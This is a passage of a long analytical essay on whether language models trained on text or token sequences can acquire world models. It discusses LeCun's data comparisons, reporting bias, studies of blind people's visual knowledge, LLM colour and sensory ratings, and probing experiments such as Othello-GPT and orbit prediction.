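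A person can have a low output rate and still need a great deal of experience. A chess player with 30 legal moves needs only about 5 bits to specify one, but may need years of practice to pick a good one. So Zheng and Meister's result doesn't refute LeCun, though it does show that the volume of someone's input or output is a poor measure of what they know.

### Whether redundancy is a waste

The most common objection to LeCun's comparison is that video is highly compressible. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 billion bits a second, but a high-quality YouTube stream takes only about 8 million, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. At the YouTube rate, 16,000 hours of video would take about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, less than LeCun's figure for the text.

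Part of this objection fails because LeCun counts the data leaving the eye, after the retina has discarded most of the raw signal. But that data still contains a lot of repetition. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* points out that looking at a bedroom wall yet again has little or no effect on anyone's understanding of the world. Children spend many of their 16,000 hours in the same few rooms.

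*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces a written version of the 2024 argument, in which LeCun grants that video is more redundant than text but says that "redundancy is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning". Self-supervised learning means training a system to predict some parts of its data from others, as language models do with words. This can work only if the parts are related. A perfectly compressed file looks like random digits, so a system trained to predict the next digit would learn nothing. Views of a cup from the left and right are redundant because the cup is a solid object, which is what the learner has to discover.

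This seems right, but it makes bytes an even worse measure of what there is to learn. A better one would be how much the past reduces uncertainty about the future:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

The first term is how unpredictable the future is to someone who hasn't seen the past, and the second is how unpredictable it remains to someone who has. Static on an old television takes a huge number of bytes to store, but the past doesn't help to predict it, so the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. For a wall that always looks the same, both terms are close to zero, and so is the difference. The difference is much larger for a child watching a cup slide towards the edge of a table, because what happens next is uncertain but depends on what has just happened.

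LeCun himself assumes something similar when he proposes that video models should ignore the details they can't predict. Much of the 10¹⁴ bytes is presumably such detail. Text is redundant too, as Shannon showed, which is why language models can learn from it. The redundancy reply therefore answers the charge that video is wasteful, but it doesn't show that more can be learned from video than from text. For that, LeCun relies on the claim that the regularities in video are physical, whereas many of those in text are about grammar and style. That claim is plausible, but its plausibility doesn't depend on the byte counts.

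### Children who see nothing

LeCun's calculation counts only data from the optic nerves, so for a child born blind the total falls from 10¹⁴ bytes to roughly zero. Yet people born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, and they know that cups fall and that tables hold things up. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on taking in a large quantity of visual data.

LeCun could reply that these children still have touch, hearing and movement. A blind child drops toys, bumps into tables and feels a full cup tip, which no language model does. He has also said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which need not even be a physical one, so nothing in his general position requires eyes. This is a good answer, but it gives up the calculation. If a smaller stream of data from the hands will do, then what matters is the kind of experience, or the chance to act and see what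 happens, and not the volume. Blindness also gives no direct support to the view that text is enough, because nobody has ever grown up on text alone. (What blind people learn about colour and appearance from other people's words is better evidence on that.)

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads. *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which is far too many, and still reaches only about 105 million words in four years. LeCun's language model reads almost 200,000 times as many. Blind children also learn to talk, so although sight might make up for the missing words in sighted children, it isn't necessary for learning to talk from so few.

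Evolution may explain some of this. If brains can model the world from the start, as Tenenbaum holds, a count that begins at birth leaves out what evolution contributed. LeCun told Manyika that human intelligence is specialised for what "evolution found was useful for our species to survive" (LeCun and Manyika), which suggests that his own count shouldn't start at birth.

One answer is that genes can't hold much information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it contains at most about 750 megabytes. By LeCun's estimate, the optic nerves deliver that much in six minutes. The genome is too small to hold a record of what our ancestors saw, but it could hold a good way of learning, or the assumption that the world consists of solid objects that persist when nobody is looking. An assumption like that might take very few bytes to store and save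 a child years of watching. If so, a machine without it might need far more data than a child, whether video or text.

### What people thought worth writing down

In the 2024 interview, Fridman objected that language is already compressed and may contain enough wisdom to build a world model from words alone. People write down a tiny fraction of what they see, and they tend to choose what matters. The sentence "The ice was too thin to walk on" takes up 31 bytes, an amount of data that, by LeCun's estimate, the optic nerves carry in less than 20 microseconds. A child could look at frozen lakes for many winters without learning that ice can be too thin to walk on, and testing it would be dangerous.

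LeCun answered that the environment is much richer than anything language can express, and that people plan physical tasks by imagining the results of their actions, without using words. He may well be right about what language leaves out, but Fridman's point was that a lot of it isn't worth having, and neither of them could settle that by counting bytes.

Text has the disadvantage of reporting bias, since writers rarely mention that ice is cold, hard and flat. A sentence can warn someone who has never seen a lake about thin ice, but whether a model can infer the rest of what the writer knew about ice depends on how much can be learned from what people write about what they leave out.

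## How much about unseen things can be inferred from words

Counting phrases would teach some facts about the world backwards, because writers prefer to mention what is unusual. In English, "black sheep" appears about 25 times as often as "white sheep", according to the blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016), though many of those uses refer to films. The ratio is 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean "white sheep" is more common. Whether a language model would conclude that most sheep are black depends on whether it does more than count phrases.

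### What writers leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked at phrase counts from roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, but writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

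People leave out what readers already know, and they also choose what to write about based on what they value. For example, a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed.

Suppose writers come across B black sheep and W white ones, and mention the colour of a fraction r_B of the black ones and r_W of the white ones. Leaving aside the idiom about disreputable relatives, the counts in text would then be in the ratio

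(black mentions) / (white mentions) = (B / W) × (r_B / r_W)

If one sheep in ten were black, B / W would be 1/9, and a ratio of 25 would mean that writers were 225 times as likely to mention the colour of a black sheep as that of a white one. But the counts would look the same if 25 out of every 26 sheep were black and writers mentioned both colours equally often. A reader can't tell these cases apart without other evidence of what writers consider worth mentioning.

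Text contains evidence of facts that writers leave unstated. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. Somebody who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" clearly expected it to break. To predict what follows the "but", a language model has to learn what writers expect, which they often don't say. Gordon and Van Durme still warned that reporting bias might set an upper limit on what anyone can learn from text. They thought people never state some basic facts, such as that you can't grab something that's out of reach.

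People do sometimes state the obvious. One reader of the blog post searched the web for "most sheep are white" and found 64 pages, compared with two for "most sheep are black", neither of which asserted it. Another reader found that "sheep" was closer to "white" than to "black" in word2vec, an early program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. That is only one example, but it suggests that even a simple learner can avoid being misled by the most common phrase.

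### The colour of bananas

Language models did poorly on the first careful tests. "Green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether models inherit this bias. They had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are".

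For objects with one typical colour, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts but only 0.40 with people's judgments (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The best model picked the typical colour 43% of the time, about as often as always choosing the most common phrase would. Paik and colleagues also used probes to read colours from the models' internal activity. The probes worked better with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, than with the text-only models. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

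In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) had already found that models of that generation were better than raw counts at judging the plausibility of common but unmentioned things, though they overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones.

These results are out of date because the models were tiny. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both trained only on text. The table gives the models' accuracy for objects with one typical colour, after five worked examples. Parameters are a model's weights, and the parameter counts for GPT-3 are estimates.

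| | Parameters | Typical colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest phrase in Google's books | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Even the figures for the largest models may be too low. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, in which it gave red as the color of picnic baskets. The others involved ambiguous questions or problems with the data. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the phrase counts.

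Liu and colleagues admit that the larger models may simply remember longer passages that state an object's usual colour. That would make the result less impressive as reasoning, but the models would still have learned the colours from text. Paik and colleagues had shown that small models couldn't learn these colours from text, and mistook that for a limit of text itself.

### What people born blind know about animals

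People who have never seen a giraffe learn most of what they know about its appearance from other people's words. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education, with another 35 sighted people tested online for comparison. The participants ranked animals by size and height, sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and said whether particular animals had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

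Blind and sighted people sorted the animals similarly by shape (a correlation of 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less so by colour (0.35). On average, the two groups also ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, as did 19 of the 20 sighted ones. But individual blind participants varied much more, and only the sighted consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

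Kim and colleagues found that blind participants agreed with sighted participants most about shape and least about colour, even though shape was the hardest to describe and colour the easiest. They measured ease of description by how briefly and consistently the sighted participants could label their piles. If the blind participants had mostly remembered what others told them, they should have known most about colour.

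The blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, a good guess about a mammal, while more than 95% of the sighted participants said skin. Asked which shape was the odd one out among a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of the sighted chose the parrot. This reasoning sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said they have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted.

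Reporting bias might also explain the result for colour. A colour can be easy to describe but rarely mentioned, although Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours. Paik and colleagues later published counts that provide some indirect evidence. In Google Books, a colour word comes before about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars, but before less than 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour. If the same is true of animals, blind people seldom hear that polar bears are white because sighted people already know it.

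The blind participants had learned from a lifetime of touching things as well as from words. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out John Locke's idea that a blind person can learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because touch has already taught them about shapes. Another experiment, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, also suggests that touch matters. Blind and sighted people were about equally likely to act out objects that can be handled, but blind people were less likely to act out animals.

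People can also infer the likely appearance of manufactured objects they have never seen. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave higher numbers for things that benefit from being colourful, such as a fairy tale book, than for things like an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

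Hauptman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questions. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups, compared with 0.59 between blind and sighted people. It explained its answer about manuals by describing what "most I've seen" look like, as a sighted person would. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. But OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a multimodal model, so a version that accepts only text may still have learned from pictures. The colour results for GPT-3 and PaLM are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

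People and models may reach the same answer in different ways. According to Hauptman and colleagues, only half of the blind participants in earlier research said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white, whereas GPT-4 correctly gives pink as the colour of axolotls. A model can store far more stated facts from its training text than any person will ever hear. It may therefore rely less on inferring an animal's appearance from its kind, so a correct colour is weak evidence that it can make such inferences.

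### Comparing the senses

Colour is only one property, and an unusually easy one to name. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rated about 4,442 words on many features. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses, such as whether a word is pleasant. They were further off on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by smell, and furthest off on motor features, such as how much people use their hands with it.

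Of the models listed by PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the research, GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, came closer to people on features related to vision. We would expect this if images supply something that text lacks, although GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, a 2023 preprint of the work, says that language alone gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge", but that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts.

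In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues described pairs of colours, tones, tastes and other stimuli to models in words or numbers, and asked how similar each pair was. The answers of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with people's in all six areas. The models' judgments even reproduced the colour wheel, and the spiral that people's judgments of musical pitch form because notes an octave apart sound alike. In contrast to the result above, learning from images didn't give GPT-4 any particular advantage on colour. Perhaps there was little left to gain, since web pages contain many numerical colour codes and musicians have written a great deal about octaves.

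The ratings for motor features record how people experience things, such as how strongly they associate a spoon with their hands. A model could predict these ratings badly and still describe correctly what a spoon is for. The poor results on motor features therefore show that text conveys this kind of experience poorly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model can explain how to use a spoon.

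Newer models do better when asked directly. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of its tests used 751 nouns that people had rated on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch and taste or smell. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.1 below the level of agreement between people, and larger models did better.

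The gap was much wider when models had to list a concept's properties themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues asked for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and compared how often people and models mentioned the senses, emotions, social life or mere word associations. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave word associations more often than people did and mentioned emotions less often. Larger models did no better, and training on images did not close the gap.

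These were abstract words, so the result is weak evidence about cups and tables. But it does show that a model can have knowledge it leaves out unless asked. Similarly, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. A household robot would need to identify the relevant property unprompted, so accurate ratings might make its knowledge seem more useful than it would be.

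### Drawing and seeing after reading

A language model that can't produce images can still write a program that draws one. Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues used this to test visual knowledge in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024). The models wrote code for shapes, objects and whole scenes, and could often improve a drawing when asked to. The pictures didn't look like photographs, and textures and precise shapes were particularly poor. But when the team trained a vision system on pictures made this way, without any photographs, it learned to some extent to distinguish the contents of real photographs.

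Drawing a bicycle in code is a harder test for a model than naming a colour, because the code has to specify where the wheels and frame go. Reporting bias could make this very hard to learn from prose, since hardly anyone writes that a bicycle's wheels are below its seat. But the web also contains a lot of drawing code written by people who can see, and a model may have learned from that instead. Such code is also text, but it is closer to a set of measurements than the prose in a novel is.

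In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, then connected them to an image-processing system and gave them a fairly small amount of training with pictures. Because they controlled each model's training text, they could see which kinds of text best prepared the models for images.

Models learned to reason about pictures mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as they were trained on more of it. Their ability to recognise what was in a picture came from a broad range of text and depended more on the image system and the later training. Descriptions of the visual world were essential, but a small share of them gave most of the benefit. This suggests that much of a multimodal model's skill at visual puzzles comes from text, and that adding more descriptions of how things look would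 do little to replace seeing them.

### Which properties come through

Many physical questions are about relations between things, such as whether one fits inside another. In an early test, *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data* (2022), Collier, Liu and Shareghi wrote 20 yes-or-no questions for each of 16 relations and removed any whose answers they found on the web. They gave the questions to 61 people with at least a master's degree, the original ChatGPT and several versions of GPT-3.

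One of the largest versions of GPT-3 did as well as people on synonyms and on inferring a thing's properties from its category ("Did Napoleon have a mouth?"). It did poorly on containment ("Can a credit card be contained in a wool fibre?"). On comparing sizes ("Is a country longer than a town?"), it got 11 out of 20, about the same as guessing, while nearly all the people got at least 17. ChatGPT got 13, or 16 when the question began by naming the relation.

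Collier and colleagues took the results on size as a sign that models trained only on language are bad at this kind of knowledge. But atlases and encyclopedias give the sizes of countries and towns, so a lack of text can't explain the results. The improvement from rewording the question also suggests that ChatGPT had learned some sizes that it failed to use. Such a weakness can disappear quickly. On questions about intensity, such as whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil, the same version of GPT-3 got 12 right, and ChatGPT, which had not learned from images, got 19.

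The models' correct answers weren't always reliable either. GPT-3 scored 18 out of 20 on cause and effect. It correctly answered that a missing wheel stops a car from running, but it also answered that a car stops a missing wheel from running. When Collier and colleagues reversed questions like this, GPT-3 failed 70% of the time and ChatGPT 50%, which suggests they relied partly on which words tend to appear together.

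Text best conveys the properties that follow from a thing's kind or purpose, because a reader can learn something about ostriches from a sentence about birds. Typical colours are more arbitrary, so learning them takes much more reading. The blind participants had trouble with them, but the largest text-only models mostly did not. Text conveys differences within a category less well. Kim and colleagues note that cherries and raspberries are both called "red", and lions and elephants are both called "large", so a reader can't learn from these words which shade of red or how large each one is.

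Published measurements, such as the heights of animals and the wavelengths of light, can fill that gap. Shapes are harder to convey, because they take many numbers to specify and few people have written those numbers down. Text probably conveys the movements and forces in everyday tasks, such as gripping a wet glass, least well.

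## Whether models trained on sequences form models of what lies behind them

A correct answer about a shark's skin or a falling glass may come from a remembered sentence, so some researchers look inside the trained network to see how it produces its answers. Much of this work uses small networks trained on game moves, taxi directions or planetary positions. Researchers know exactly what lies behind these sequences, so they can check whether the network represents it.

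### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, a researcher runs many sequences through the network, saves the activations and pairs each list with the true value of some quantity, such as the latitude of a city. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each activation, plus a constant:

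estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

If the estimates are accurate for sequences the probe wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that quantity.

However, a flexible probe could calculate the answer itself from little more than a record of the tokens. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained network with random weights and count only the improvement over that result. The network may also contain information that a probe can read but that the network never uses to produce its output.

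An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher alters some of the network's activations partway through the calculation, so that the probe gives a different value, and lets the network finish. If the output changes to fit the new value, the network was relying on those activations.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can alter many squares, so anyone who has only the list of moves must work out the board to know which moves are legal. The network received each move as one of 60 tokens, with no description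 of the board or of which squares were next to each other.

After the network was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

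Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe that was itself a small neural network got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations to change the colour of one disc in this probe's output. Checked against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's top move predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, which the network can't have seen in training.

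*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network records whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe trained on ownership labels was right about 99.6% of squares. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's record of a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. The first probes' failure is a good reason to be careful about concluding that a network doesn't represent something, because researchers may have described it in terms the network doesn't use.

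The network seems to use both its representation of the board and some shortcuts. From about halfway through a game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. A simpler rule may be enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Even then, editing the board representation changed the predictions, which suggests that the network was still using it.

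According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LeCun holds that models that produce one token at a time lack world models in principle. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. It learned by next-token prediction and uses a representation of a board it never saw. But Othello has exact rules and a board of only 64 squares, and 20 million games cover it far more thoroughly than books cover ordinary physical settings such as kitchens.

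### Places and dates in Llama 2

Language models trained on ordinary text also represent some facts about the world in a form that linear probes can recover. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places to Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta, and trained linear probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. It scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died.

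A probe could get a high score even if the model represented only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its own training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of that data. On their error measure, where random guessing gives 0.5, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geography, and they don't rule out that it represents only which regions, of various sizes, each place belongs to.

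There is less evidence that the model uses this map. In the smallest Llama 2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit whose activation tracked release dates. When they set it to different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. Switching off a unit that tracked location made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" in some sentences. But they didn't move a city on the internal map and check whether the model then described a different route to it, which would be the closest equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello.

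The locations of cities are also fixed, whereas a world model has to represent how a situation changes. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this and describe representations of space and time as basic ingredients of a world model.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The Othello board follows exactly from the moves, but readers of ordinary text usually have to guess at much of the situation. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks keep track of this uncertainty. One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next. If b(s) is the reader's probability that the source is in state s, then after seeing the token x, the probability of state s′ should be

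b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

Here P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that a source in state s produces x and moves to s′, and P(x) is the probability the reader gave x beforehand. Suppose the reader starts with no idea which state the source is in and sees a 0. This was either the fixed 0, which had a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, which had a probability of 1/6. The reader should therefore be two-thirds sure that the fixed 1 comes next. If a 1 comes next, it must be the fixed one, so the reader knows that a random digit and then a 0 will follow.

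A reader who has seen no digits and one who has just seen 0 and then 1 should both give even odds on the next digit, but only the second knows which digit follows that one. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would not distinguish these cases, so it would predict the following digit less accurately.

Shai and colleagues trained networks on two harder sources. For one, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear probe of the network's 64 activations found nearly the same fractal. To check that the probe wasn't imposing this shape, they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, and the pattern collapsed to a point. The other source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's internal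 states matched the distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

This is good evidence that training a network to predict the next token can make it keep information about later ones, as the mathematics of prediction suggests it should. But the sources had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by this rule. They also point out that the beliefs needed for natural language would require more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would discard.

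### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can predict legal moves in a game almost perfectly with no information about the board. In the paper's version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

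Their main test used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third on random routes. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, all three nearly always produced routes that a car could follow, and the first found the shortest one 97% of the time.

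Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same junction as leading to the same place. If the drivers are heading for the same destination, the possible ways to continue from that junction are identical. The "consistency" column below shows how well each network's output matched this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. In the detour test, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, and the network had to carry on from there.

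| Training routes | Probe reads current junction | Consistency | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The probe could usually identify the current junction from the networks trained on short routes, but those networks could not find their way after a few wrong turns. A successful probe can therefore reveal little about how a network will handle new situations.

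Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's directions. The map from the network trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when they added random mistakes to correct directions as often as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. But the same network also handled detours best, and 97% of its trips were valid even with a 50% chance of a detour at every turn, so a strange map is weaker evidence of practical failure than it looks.

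The training routes seem to have made the difference. Random journeys include many recoveries from wrong turns, which efficient journeys lack. The network trained on random journeys also had about three times as many journeys to learn from as the same-sized network trained on nearly shortest routes, so the amount of data may have helped too. Similarly, on the same kinds of test, the Othello network trained on random games did nearly perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as someone changed its moves. The championship network, however, had fewer than 150,000 games to learn from.

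### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the movements of planets learns why they move. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

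F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, or something equivalent, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces.

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on examples of forces, but it still predicted forces poorly. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

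A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so nothing in the training data could reveal m₂, which could make the test seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by providing two of the true forces for each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it didn't recover the law either.

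A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), explains much of the failure. The original network received positions as tokens, with 7,000 possible tokens for each coordinate. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have calculated the force. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

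What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well. Two consecutive positions give the planet's location and velocity, which are enough to calculate its motion from Newton's law in this simulation. The networks that saw more positions predicted the motion more accurately, but learned something closer to Kepler's earlier description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's explanation of them.

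So a network with enough context would have gained little by calculating forces. An ellipse is a correct model of an orbit and was the better one for the task, but it would not help with a thrown ball or a collision.

### Partial rules and altered cases

The positive and negative results are compatible, because many partial rules can together predict familiar cases as well as one general model. A network trained on taxi routes could learn several common ways from Harlem to Wall Street without connecting them into a map. Researchers can distinguish partial rules from a general model only by altering the case, as with the cup that somebody hangs on a hook before the table moves. Forced detours, flipped discs and questions about forces are all such alterations.

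The two kinds of evidence on Othello answer different questions. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to report the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Even a probe that is correct on 99.6% of squares would get at least one of the 64 squares wrong on nearly a quarter of boards, if its errors were independent. Vafa and colleagues also used 100 examples to teach a network a new task that depended only on the board. It was no better than an untrained network at giving the same answer for games that had reached the same position. The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, while the new-task result suggests that such networks don't readily use it for anything else.

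The quality of a network's model therefore depends heavily on whether its training data includes unusual cases. Human writing may include more of them than a record of efficient taxi rides does. Reporting bias leaves ordinary facts out of text, but it also fills text with accidents and mistakes, which may work something like detours. But each physical situation appears in text far less often than a Manhattan junction appears in 91 million random journeys.

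### How far this carries over to large language models

Larger networks can learn the Othello board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and found that they learned the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy. But this doesn't show what the same models learn about tables and cups from prose.

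There is some evidence that language models track the situations described in text. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study that further trained two language models on simple artificial texts and found that their activations at least weakly encoded the state of those situations. Language models therefore don't completely lack a persistent representation of the world, though Zidan and colleagues consider this lack a general weakness.

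Papers from 2026 still disagree about what these results show, partly because they emphasise different ones. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that the Othello pattern "appears at scale", citing the map in Llama 2 and a finding that a model's activations after reading a prompt already encode general features of the whole answer it is about to write. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts the evidence from games and geography but says that language models are often "reactive rather than truly predictive", and cites the taxi study's finding that small changes can break them. The first paper somewhat overstates the importance of the Llama 2 result, since storing where cities are is much easier than tracking a changing board. The second relies partly on evidence from small networks trained only on directions.

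Vafa and colleagues tested large language models directly in both of their studies. In 2024 they gave models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. In 2025 they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

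Models like these can certainly state Newton's law, so missing text can't explain the second result. They failed to use the law where it applied. The orbit network failed differently, because it was trained only on positions and had to discover the law from them. The small networks are therefore a poor guide to how much physics large models have learned, but they may be a better guide to how reliably large models apply what they have learned.

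Research on new situations described in a model's prompt supports the same conclusion. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites one study in which a longer prompt caused a model's activations to reorganise suddenly to reflect the new situation, and another arguing that the model may be unable to use such representations in its later predictions. According to the 2026 paper's title, worked examples in the prompt can get models to use them. If so, a wrong answer about a new situation doesn't show that the model failed to represent it.

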